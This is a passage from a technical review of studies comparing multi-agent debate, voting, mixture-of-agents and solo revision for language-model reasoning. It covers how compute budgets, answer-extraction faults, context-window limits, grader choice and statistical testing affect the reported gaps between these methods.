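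### Debating only some questions

Hu and colleagues let each method generate at most 960 tokens per question. A single pass could use all 960, while each of three voting samples could use 320. Their debate split the allowance over seven calls. Two agents each got 192 tokens for a first answer, 128 for a rebuttal and 64 for a closing statement, and a moderator got 192 for the verdict. With 300 questions from MuSiQue and 150 from GSM8K, the accuracies in percent were:

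| Model and benchmark | Single pass | Vote over three | Debate | At least one method correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

Debate scored highest only with Llama on MuSiQue, where it answered ten more questions correctly than the vote. Even that comparison was not at equal compute, because the median debate on MuSiQue generated 422 to 518 tokens and the median vote 26 to 117, depending on the model.

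The GSM8K results probably reflect the token allowances more than the methods. In *Think More or Read More?*, a single chain on GSM8K kept improving up to about 276 tokens, and these debaters had 192 for their first answer. Ministral's vote scored 16 points below its single pass. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, because some samples contained garbled arithmetic or no answer. Debate's 4.6-point lead over that vote is therefore weak evidence that debate helps.

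The last column of the table shows the score of a perfect selector, which picks a method with the right answer whenever there is one. On MuSiQue, this score is about 14 points above that of the best single method. Part of that gap is due to chance, because even two runs of the same voting method would each solve some questions that the other missed.

Hu and colleagues looked for a cheap way to capture some of the gap by debating only where the vote shows disagreement. For Llama on MuSiQue, the questions divide as follows:

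| Result of the vote | Questions | Wrong answers that debate corrected | Right answers that debate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three samples agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All three differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

With Llama, debate clearly helped only when all three answers differed. The pattern was weaker with Ministral, which had 14 corrections and 9 losses on those questions. Voting first and debating only after a three-way split beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but both intervals include zero.

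The rule also misses most of the questions that debate would fix. In 31 of the 47 corrections (66%), at least two samples had agreed on a wrong answer. (The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous votes, but only 17 were.) Asking Llama to criticize its own unanimous answers did not help find these questions, because it changed all 127 answers, right or wrong.

The results on the 74 questions where three samples gave three different answers also do not show that debate is the best use of extra tokens. The vote had no majority on these questions and was only 16% accurate, but a few more samples might have produced a majority. The fair comparison is between debate and a larger vote, which is not among the study's three methods.

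### The positive result

With Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, Wunderlich and colleagues got these best results for each method:

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | one call | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4 |

Self-refinement scored below the single pass. The ranking of the other methods was similar on BIG-Bench Hard.

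Out of 1,000 questions, debate answered 13 more correctly than voting did, and mixture-of-agents answered 27 more. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences, which could be smaller than the margins for the individual accuracies because all the methods answered the same questions. If one method was right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions, the margin for a difference would be 2.4 points. Debate's lead of 1.3 points would fall within that margin, and mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points would slightly exceed it. This calculation overstates the evidence for both leads, because each figure is the best of several configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit classes both leads as undetermined.

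The models tested also limit how far the result generalizes. Neither Llama model is a reasoning model, and the researchers stored each parameter in only four bits to save memory. In the study, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method. No configuration of Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, even when it used more compute than one pass of the 70B model, which scored 64.3%.

In mixture-of-agents, the size of the models that write drafts mattered more than the size of the model that merges them. Using the 8B model only for the final merge lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while using it for all the drafts lowered accuracy to 52.9%. Adding small models to a group of large ones could also lower accuracy. Wunderlich and colleagues report 67.5% for three large and two small models in four layers, and 70.1% for three large models alone in two layers.

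### Why the results differ

Wunderlich and colleagues match methods by machine time, which favours debate and mixture-of-agents because it gives little weight to reading input. With prompts of 100 tokens and answers of 300, their best debate uses about as much machine time as 9 samples and about as many total tokens as 17. But voting scored no higher than 68.7% at any budget up to about 20 times a single pass, so matching total tokens instead would not have changed debate's lead.

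The choice of compute unit matters more for mixture-of-agents. The best configuration makes 16 calls, with 55 drafts in total as input. Under the same assumptions, it uses about as much machine time as 20 samples and about as many total tokens as 57. No vote in the study was that large, but the flat curve after ten samples suggests a larger vote would have gained little.

Studies disagree on whether debate helps weaker or stronger models more. On AIME, Yang and colleagues found debate most useful with their weakest models. Ferreira and colleagues found the reverse in mixed teams, where debate beat the vote by 0.4 points when all three models were strong but lost by 2.9 when one was middling and two were weak. Tran and Kiela's results on MuSiQue were most favourable to debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, their strongest model, but debate fell further behind with DeepSeek-R1-70B than with Qwen3-30B,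 although DeepSeek scored higher. They also compared a single agent with a chain of agents on five Gemini models with no limit on thinking. The single agent scored 0.2 to 3.9 points higher on every model, and the gap showed no trend with model strength.

**Difficulty.** Debate might plausibly help more on hard questions. If only one of several agents finds the right answer, a vote will usually miss it, but a debate gives that agent a chance to convince the rest. Yang and colleagues looked at MATH-500 problems that exactly one of four agents solved at first. After four rounds of debate, the final answer was right on 64% of them. With Qwen2.5-3B, debate also did better relative to voting on the harder problems in the set.

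Other results do not support the idea that debate helps more on harder questions. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the single agent scored 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and debate trailed the vote by 2.0 points instead of 0.3. Hu and colleagues found that debate with Llama gained most on three-hop questions, not on four-hop ones. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra compute raised accuracy by 9.0 points on hard questions and 2.2 on easy ones, but those figures average over all their methods, including voting, so they do not show that debate uses the extra compute better.

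As samples accumulate, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, and further samples rarely change it. Debate and mixture-of-agents can still change which answer is most common, so they might outperform voting at budgets where voting has stopped improving. The results of Wunderlich and colleagues fit this explanation. Voting levelled off at about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five models and four layers, or 16 calls, and tended to do worse in larger configurations.

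Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's results count against the idea that, as a general rule, debate overtakes voting once voting nears its limit. Debate still trailed voting, although increasing the vote from 16 samples to 24 changed the gap by only about a point, which suggests voting had little left to gain.

Saturation helps explain the results of Hu and colleagues. A vote over three samples is far from its limit, so a method that gets more tokens can easily beat it.

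The leading method can change with the budget, as it did for Tran and Kiela between 100 and 1,000 thinking tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting below about three times the compute of a single pass and mixture-of-agents above that. Budget does not explain why they found debate ahead and Ferreira and colleagues did not, because both studies used eight or nine calls for debate and nine or ten for voting.

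There may be little disagreement left to explain among the comparisons of debate with voting. Debate's lead in Wunderlich and colleagues' study and its deficits in the two MMLU-Pro comparisons are all 2 points or less, which is within the uncertainty of a typical experiment of this kind.

Mixture-of-agents beat voting on MMLU-Pro by 2.7 points in one study and trailed it by 7.2 in another, too large a gap for the choice of compute unit to explain. The two studies used models of different sizes, 70 and 8 billion parameters, but Wunderlich and colleagues also found mixture-of-agents among the most efficient methods with the 8B model. The best configuration in one study had four layers, while the other study used two. Two layers were enough to reach 70.1% with three 70B models, so depth alone is an unlikely cause. Running both mixture-of-agents designs on the same model and questions, against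 votes of up to about 60 samples, would show whether prompts or answer extraction caused the gap.

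## Scoring errors and chance differences

Two equally accurate methods can get different scores because the scoring treats their outputs differently, or because one does better by chance on the questions in the test. Most gaps between debate and voting at equal compute are only 1 to 3 points, and either cause can produce a gap of that size.

### Finding the answer in a reply

Debaters quote one another, so a scoring script that takes the first answer in a reply may record another debater's answer. The script can then mark a correct debate answer wrong or an incorrect one right. This error barely affects voting over independent samples, which have no other agents to quote.

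Scoring the last stated answer instead, as Ferreira and colleagues do, can also cause errors. A script that simply extracts the last option letter would score "The answer is D, not B" as B.

An evaluation also needs a rule for ties. Ferreira and colleagues take the tied answer that came first, in both debates and votes, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits the credit among the tied answers. Either rule is fair as long as the evaluation uses it for both methods.

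### Replies with no readable answer

Researchers usually count a reply without a readable answer as wrong, which penalizes some methods more than others because they produce far more of these replies. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, the script found no answer in 16.0% of single-pass replies, 7.1% of voting samples and 4.1% of debate replies. Many single-pass replies reached the length limit before giving a conclusion. When this happens, a single pass gets the question wrong, while a vote or a debate can still use its other replies.

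Unreadable replies could account for about half of debate's lead over a single pass. The single pass answered 102 of 250 questions correctly, or 40.8%, and debate scored 56.7%. If the single pass had been right as often on its 40 unreadable replies as on the other 210, it would have scored 48.6%, and debate's lead would have been 8 points instead of 16. The real effect is probably smaller, because models tend to run out of space on harder questions.

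Such faults can also lower the multi-agent method's scores. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, AgentVerse with Llama 3.1 8B scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks, while a single step-by-step answer from the same model scored between 40% and 86%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suspects that the small model could not follow AgentVerse's procedure, in which case the scores are weak evidence about debate. Without this pairing of method and model, the average deficit in the audit falls from 4.2 points to 3.6.

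### Transcripts that leave no room to answer

A debater's prompt grows each round, and the prompt and reply must fit together in the context window, the number of tokens a model can handle at once. The software running the model may set this window well below the model's maximum.

Five of the 23 models that Ferreira and colleagues tested wrote tens of thousands of thinking tokens per turn, in context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. By the later rounds, the transcript filled the window and the models returned empty replies. The software raised no error, and the scoring script marked the empty replies wrong. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K, MMLU and the biographies, 93% to 100% of the final replies were empty.

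This fault accounted for nearly all of debate's apparent deficit against voting:

| Treatment of the affected runs | Debate's average lead over the vote, in points |
|---|---|
| Included as first run | −1.84 |
| Left out | −0.30 |
| Repeated with a window of 131,000 tokens | −0.06 |

The averages cover 276 debate-vote pairs. A debate whose score drops from 90% to zero lowers the average by a third of a percentage point, so five or six such failures would be enough to produce the whole deficit.

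The largest correction that Ferreira and colleagues report is for Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA. Its debates scored 24% with the 16,000-token window, about what guessing among four options would give, and 82% with the large one. Empty replies seem to explain the low score, since accuracy rose steadily as their share fell, and models whose transcripts already fitted the smaller window gained nothing from a larger one. Without a count of the empty replies, the low score would look like strong evidence that debate harms the model's reasoning.

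Ferreira and colleagues recommend a context window of at least the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens allowed per turn. Their hardware could not always support a window that large. With three agents that could each think for about 40,000 tokens, third-round prompts reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, and the software had to shorten the replies to fit.

A different fault in the same study favoured debate. The software was meant to give reasoning models 40,960 thinking tokens, but it identified them by name and missed eight, which got only 4,096. On GPQA Diamond, many of these models' independent samples stopped in the middle of a derivation. For one model, the script could read an answer in only 60% of the voting samples. Debate was less affected because models could start from one another's answers in later rounds and finish sooner. Debate initially led voting by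 3.2 points across all 23 models. When the researchers repeated the runs with the full allowance, some voting scores rose by as much as 34 points, and debate trailed by 0.6 points.

Some of the study's MMLU-Pro scores may still contain such faults. Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% alone but only 61% with a vote over nine samples, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone but only 53% with debate. Drops that large suggest missing answers. Leaving out the three Qwen3.5 models would widen the vote's average lead over debate on MMLU-Pro from 2.0 points to 2.8, so these scores don't explain why debate scores lower.

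### Models as graders

Free-form text needs another model as the grader. Ferreira and colleagues used a script to split each biography into claims at its bullet points. Three models (Google's Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS) then compared each claim with a reference article and labelled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A biography's score is the share of its claims that are supported, leaving out the unverifiable ones.

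Scoring errors can also come from misreading the label. Because "unsupported" contains "supported", a simple text search for "supported" would count a rejection as an approval. Ferreira and colleagues' script counts "unsupported" as unverifiable.

The graders' verdicts depended more on which company made the grader than on the grader's size. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On the claims, kappa was 0.76 between the two OpenAI models, although one is six times as large as the other, and about 0.57 between Gemma and each OpenAI model. Gemma was also more lenient in a reverse check, where the graders looked for facts from the reference article in each biography. It found 39.8% of them, and each OpenAI model found about 10%.

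One of the study's findings depends on the grader. In some debates, each agent had to adopt a persona, such as a pirate captain or a Taoist sage. Personas lowered the biography scores by 7.4 points when Gemma graded them, but did not lower them when either OpenAI model did. Ferreira and colleagues averaged the two OpenAI graders first and then averaged the result with Gemma, so that the two similar graders together counted no more than Gemma. They report separate results for each grader only for personas, so it is unclear how much the grader affects the vote's 9-point lead over debate on the biographies. No person labelled the claims, so the study cannot show which grader is right.

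The scoring rule favors models that decline to write some of the biographies. LFM2.5-1.2B, one of the smallest models in the study, had the best single-agent score on the biographies, at 87.3%, partly because models from its family declined to write about up to 10 of the 40 people in some runs.

### Comparing two methods question by question

Perfect scoring would still leave chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats this kind of variation within a benchmark.

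Suppose debate answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and a vote answers 80. If each method had answered a different set of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 11 points. Giving both methods the same questions reduces the margin, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The comparison then depends only on the questions that exactly one method gets right. Suppose there are 15 of these, and debate gets 9 right and the vote gets the other 6.

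McNemar's test treats those 15 questions as coin tosses. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would occur 61% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and statisticians usually want it below 5% before they claim a difference. The p-value is 12% for a split of 11 to 4 and 3.5% for a split of 12 to 3. With 15 such questions out of 100, debate would therefore need a nine-point lead to meet the 5% threshold.

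The same figures give a margin of error. If n is the number of questions and d the share that exactly one method gets right, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(d/n).

With d at 0.15 and n at 100, the margin is 7.6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 4.6-point deficit for debate to a 10.6-point lead. This value of d is realistic, since Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's comparison of debate with voting on 250 MMLU-Pro questions has a margin of 5 points, which corresponds to a d of about 0.16.

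A paired bootstrap, which resamples questions and keeps both methods' results on each question together, gives nearly the same interval. It also works where McNemar's test does not, for example with partial credit or averages over several models.

A bootstrap interval covers only the chance variation in whatever is resampled. Ferreira and colleagues resampled their 80 mixed teams, not the questions, so their interval shows how much the result depends on which teams they happened to form. It leaves out chance in the choice of questions, because every team answered the same 100 per benchmark. To check the effect of that choice, they repeated the experiment with new questions. The average gap hardly changed, but some benchmarks switched between showing a clear difference and not showing one.

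### How many questions a test needs

Before an experiment, researchers can calculate how many questions they need to detect a gain of a given size. The usual target is 80% power, which means that a real gain of that size would produce a statistically clear result four times out of five. If g is the gain as a fraction, the number of questions is about

n = 7.85 × d/g².

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a 3-point gain when d is 15%, a test needs about 1,300 questions. Other cases, rounded, are:

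| True gain | d = 10% | d = 15% | d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 23,500 |

Most debate experiments are much smaller. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, enough to detect a gain of about 8 points at a d of 15%. Eighteen of the comparisons in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit use 20 tasks each, and their margin of error at the same d would be 17 points. Finding no clear difference on a small test is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

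Running both methods several times on the same questions averages out the randomness in the models' answers, but it cannot correct for a set of questions that happens to suit one method.

### Many comparisons

When there are no real differences to find, one test in 20 at the 5% level will still show one, on average, and a set of 20 independent tests will produce at least one false finding 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's version multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It gives the same protection against false findings and misses fewer real differences. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied Holm's version to four comparisons and fixed the plan for the experiment before analysing any outcome.

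In Ferreira and colleagues' 20 comparisons of mixed teams, debate had one clear win and the vote had five. After a Bonferroni correction, debate has none and the vote has two, both for three-model teams, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The interval for debate's win, from 0.9 to 4.6 points, implies a p-value of about 0.3%, which the correction raises to 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

Testing many models can produce false findings in the same way. On GPQA Diamond, 19 of the 23 models showed no clear difference between debate and the vote, two did better with debate, and two did better with the vote. A paper that happened to use one of the models that did better with debate could have reported a significant gain.

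### An 18-point gap that disappeared

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much two setups' scores can differ when there is no reason for them to. They used the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a shop's database. The scoring compares the final database with the correct one. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer in 100 tasks.

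The researchers had wanted to test whether notes about failed attempts help an agent on its next try. One setup used no notes. In another, called pull, the agent got a summary of the notes at the start. In the last, called intercept, the software added a warning whenever the agent repeated an action from a failed attempt. On the first try there are no notes yet, so all three setups should do equally well. They solved 54, 62 and 44 tasks, respectively. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then repeated the experiment with the same tasks and fresh model output, which they call a second seed. The gaps on the first try, in points, were:

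| Comparison | First run | Second run | Both runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 (−1 to +15) |
| No notes minus intercept | +10 | 0 | +5 (−2 to +12) |
| Pull minus no notes | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |

The 18-point gap had a p-value of 1.2% after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, so the researchers could have reported it as a real effect from the first run alone. They suspected that a small flaw in the pull setup explained the gap, but withdrew that explanation after the second run.

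Kaliyev and Maryanskyy regard only the setup without notes and the intercept setup as fully equivalent. The pull setup still runs its code for adding a summary, although that code returns the text unchanged when there are no notes. In a separate check on ten tasks, the first requests were byte-identical in all three setups. The differences must arise later, when the simulated customer words a request differently and the conversation takes another course. Repeating a single setup on 30 tasks changed its score by at most 3.3 points, or one task, but so small a sample could easily miss a larger variation.

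The researchers list ten published gains for multi-agent systems. Seven of them are smaller than 12 points, the upper end of the interval for the equivalent setups. The researchers acknowledge that this does not refute any of the ten, which come from other models and tasks.

The 12-point figure should not carry over to question answering either, since it varies even within customer service. Haiku showed no gaps on 30 airline tasks, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed gaps of 3 to 20 points on 30 retail tasks. Much of this spread is sampling error. In the first run, exactly one of the two equivalent setups succeeded on 32% of the tasks, which gives a margin of 11 points with 100 tasks. If that share were 15% on a question-answering test of the same size, the margin would be 7.6 points, and a larger test would have a smaller margin.

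Question answering has no simulated customer to add variation, and a vote over nine samples varies less from run to run than one long conversation. Chance affects a debate more than a vote, because one unusual first answer changes what every other agent reads. Researchers can measure this by running the same debate twice on the same questions and counting how often the final answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

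### Choosing the best design on the test questions

Chance also favours whichever design researchers pick after seeing the scores. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulation of equally good designs, the risk of a false gain grew with the number of designs tried:

| Designs tried | Average overstatement of the winner's lead, in points | False gains, judged on the questions used to choose | False gains, judged on new questions |
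|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 6.9 | 24.6% | 2.0% |

When researchers try many designs and keep the one with the highest score, they favor designs that scored well by chance, and those chance gains do not carry over to new questions. A correction for multiple comparisons can guard against such false gains, but only if the researchers report how many designs they tried.

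Selection can also inflate the baseline's score. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, each single-agent score that Jwalapuram and colleagues published is the best of several entries. If six entries differ only by chance, the best will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above their mean. That inflation could be as large as the 4.1 points by which the multi-agent systems in that study trailed the vote.

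## Measuring what the exchange of messages adds

Careful scoring and a large test can show that debate beats a baseline, but not why. An agent that revises its answer in a debate both answers the question again and reads what other agents wrote, and either step could change the answer. For example, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that accuracy on CommonsenseQA always fell after debate, but the agents might have lost accuracy just by answering the question again.

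### Corrections and losses

Researchers can count how many answers change from wrong to right in a round and how many from right to wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a threshold from these counts. Let p be the share of agents with right answers before a round, a the chance that an agent corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that an agent abandons a right one.

1. The wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so corrections add (1 − p)a to accuracy.
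2. The right answers make up p of the total, so losses subtract pb.
3. Accuracy therefore changes by (1 − p)a − pb.
4. The change is zero when p equals p* = a/(a + b). Below this threshold debate raises accuracy, and above it debate lowers accuracy.

With a = 0.30 and b = 0.05, the threshold is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy gain 12 points and lose 3, so they rise to 69%. Agents that start at 95% gain 1.5 points and lose 4.75, so they fall to about 92%. They get worse because they have so few wrong answers to correct, even though an agent is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Each further round removes 35% of the remaining distance to the threshold.

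A checker that blocks bad revisions raises the threshold. At 90% accuracy, this debate would gain 3 points and lose 4.5, so it would break even if the checker blocked a third of the losses.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates in debates among ten copies of a small model. They used GSM-Hard and a set of difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. The thresholds below follow from their rates, and all figures are percentages:

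| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Threshold | Single pass | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.8 | 6.9 | 73 | 25.6 | 58.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.7 | 70.0 | 13 | 24.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 8.0 | 10.9 | 42 | 19.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU | 18.9 | 12.9 | 59 | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard MMLU | 17.7 | 14.8 | 54 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
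| Llama 3.1 8B, hard MMLU | 15.8 | 21.4 | 42 | 46.0 | 45.0 |

Accuracy rose in the four cases that started below the threshold and fell in the two that started above it. This is only a rough check, because the rates come from the same debates as the results, and the formula describes individual agents' accuracy while the last column gives the accuracy of a vote among ten agents.

The formula also assumes that a and b don't depend on how many peers are right, but Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that they do. The researchers used the answer key to control how many of a GPT-4o agent's four peers answered correctly. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

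A threshold measured on one benchmark therefore averages over questions on which debate has very different effects, and it may not hold on another benchmark. The steep rise also suggests that debate mostly reinforces the answer most agents already hold, which a vote would pick without any messages.

### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds little to a vote. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the probability that the agent gives that answer. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for each answer it read and for its own answer.

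Suppose five agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 60%. On average, three of their five answers will be right, and adding those answers brings the counts to six out of ten, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, five right answers would raise the belief to 80%, and only one would lower it to 40%, but the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, stays at 60%. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its present value.

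A vote can still help, because it combines several answers. In this example, a vote over the first five answers is right 68% of the time. After one exchange, this falls to 67% because the agents have all read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The result assumes that the agents are identical, that they all read one another's answers, and that every answer adds the same count, whatever argument comes with it. A clear refutation then has no more influence than a bare wrong answer, so the model excludes the main way debate is supposed to help.

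The evidence from Choi and colleagues is mixed on whether real agents behave like this. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average accuracy of individual agents on professional medicine was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds. On formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The first of these rounds also appears to come after an exchange. Accuracy on arithmetic in that round is 54.0%, compared with 81.4% for a single pass by the same model. If the round does follow an exchange, the roughly flat curve from that round onward leaves out the largest change.

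Choi and colleagues then altered the debate so that it would favour right answers. The averages below are for Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks after five exchanges:

| Method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.8 |
| An agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority | 75.2 |
| An agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time | 75.8 |
| An agent keeps its answer once it is right | 82.9 |
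| Vote over the first answers, no debate | 76.9 |

The version that keeps right answers can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key. It sets b to zero, which moves the threshold to 100%. Its high score does not show that the messages are useful, because agents would also improve if they kept their right answers and retried the other questions without exchanging messages. The two practical versions help by making debate more like a vote, but both still score below the vote.

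### Revision without peers

To isolate the effect of reading peers, researchers can ask agents to revise as often as in a debate, but show them only their own previous answers. Hao and colleagues did this with five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The agents revised their answers only on the 1,040 questions where they had disagreed:

| Condition | Answers changed, disputed questions, % | Individual accuracy, disputed questions, % | Vote accuracy, all questions, % | Tokens per question |
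|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | none | 36.9 | 76.2 | 3,500 |
| Revision alone | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.4 | 4,469 |
| Revision after reading peers' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.2 | 4,522 |
| Revision after reading answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.4 | 7,019 |

More than a third of the answers changed without any message from a peer. Revision alone improved on the first vote by 1.1 points, the same gain as full debate, and used far fewer tokens. Without this control, the whole gain would have appeared to come from debate. The vote was right only after full debate on 107 questions and right only after revision alone on another 107. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +0.6 points, so any benefit of the messages to the vote was small.

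Reading peers' messages did improve individual accuracy, by 3.7 points on the disputed questions. When an agent switches from a wrong minority answer to a correct majority answer, individual accuracy rises but the vote doesn't change. This probably explains part of the difference between the individual and majority-vote results.

The control has to use the same wording as the debate, because wording can affect how often a model changes its answer. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate also varies greatly between models. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, revision alone changed 12% of answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% from Qwen3-Plus.

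Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared three-agent debate to the same number of rounds of revision alone. The difference in accuracy was inconclusive for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. Debate did better with Llama 3.1 8B, but mainly because revision alone lowered that model's accuracy. Revision alone can therefore be a weak baseline, so it is useful to also compare debate to a vote over the first answers.

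Debate beat that vote by 1.2 points with both Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive 0.5 points with Llama. Batra and colleagues describe the comparison as equal in compute, but the vote used three calls and the debate used twelve, so the 1.2-point leads do not establish a gain at equal compute.

### Messages about other questions

Messages also make the prompt longer, which can affect a model whatever the messages contain. A placebo control keeps the extra text but makes it irrelevant, by giving agents messages written about other questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this control alongside revision alone. In the table, each accuracy in percent has the token count per question in brackets:

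| Model and benchmark | Debate | Messages about other questions | Revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 (18,240) | 63.2 (13,410) | 61.0 (5,396) |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 (23,816) | 31.3 (21,272) | 48.3 (10,707) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 (17,809) | 40.3 (15,363) | 41.0 (5,335) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU | 60.7 (17,401) | 65.0 (14,067) | 66.7 (6,170) |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard MMLU | 62.0 (28,631) | 65.3 (21,729) | 65.3 (12,831) |
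| Llama 3.1 8B, hard MMLU | 45.0 (18,723) | 43.7 (15,500) | 47.7 (7,009) |

Debate scored below revision alone in all six cases and below the placebo in five. It used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revision alone. On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored 33 points higher with debate than with a single pass. Without the other baselines, that gain would have appeared to come from debate, but revision alone added 35 points.

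The Qwen results on GSM-Hard are the most precise, because they come from 1,017 questions. The other rows use 100 questions, each run three times, so their smaller gaps could be due to chance. The token counts appear to cover only the ten calls of the last round. The placebo's counts may be estimates, because its listed output token count is identical to that of revision alone in every row.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment also included a placebo, which replaced the real messages with mismatched ones of the same length in characters. Debate scored 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with mismatched ones, a gap of about four questions out of 250. A vote over the debaters' first answers scored 0.8 points lower than the debate, with an interval from 5.1 points lower to 3.4 higher, and would have used 78% fewer tokens.

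Unrelated messages can themselves change a model's accuracy, because coherent reasoning about another arithmetic problem may suggest a useful step or distract the model. Ministral scored 17 points lower on GSM-Hard with unrelated messages than when it revised alone. If unrelated messages lower accuracy, real messages can score higher than them without improving on revision alone. An experiment therefore needs both controls, unrelated messages and no messages, to show that the content of the messages helps.

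### Agreement on wrong answers

Even when the messages have little effect on accuracy, they make agents agree more. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 41 questions (16.4%) after debate, compared with 6 questions (2.4%) for five independent answers. Someone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

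Batra and colleagues also found more unanimous errors after debate than after revision alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. To measure how much independent evidence three agents provide, they used the correlation ρ between the agents' successes and failures. Three votes are then worth

3/(1 + 2ρ)

independent votes. The value is three if the agents' errors are unrelated and one if the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debaters were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds. Agents that revised alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

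By round twelve of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% with revision alone. Most of this agreement came from reinforcing the initial majority. When three agents started split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

Agents often adopt a new answer before they work through the problem again. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, this immediate answer already matched the new one in 65% of cases, compared with 22% under revision alone. The reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers' messages may therefore justify a choice it has already made.

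### Disagreement without a change of position

Frequent disagreement in a transcript does not show that any model changed position. Qian studied groups of two or three models debating 50 opinion questions about politics and society, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Each reply came with the model's current answer choice and a label for how far the model agreed with the previous speaker.

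The instructions strongly affected stated agreement. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in two-member debates, models switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns. Over whole debates, their final option matched their initial one in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

These questions have no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether the models should have changed their minds. The models could also see their initial answers throughout, which may have encouraged them to stay consistent. GPT-4o changed its answers much more often on factual questions in tests by Hao and colleagues, but those tests counted only questions on which the agents had disagreed.

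### Changing what the debaters aim for

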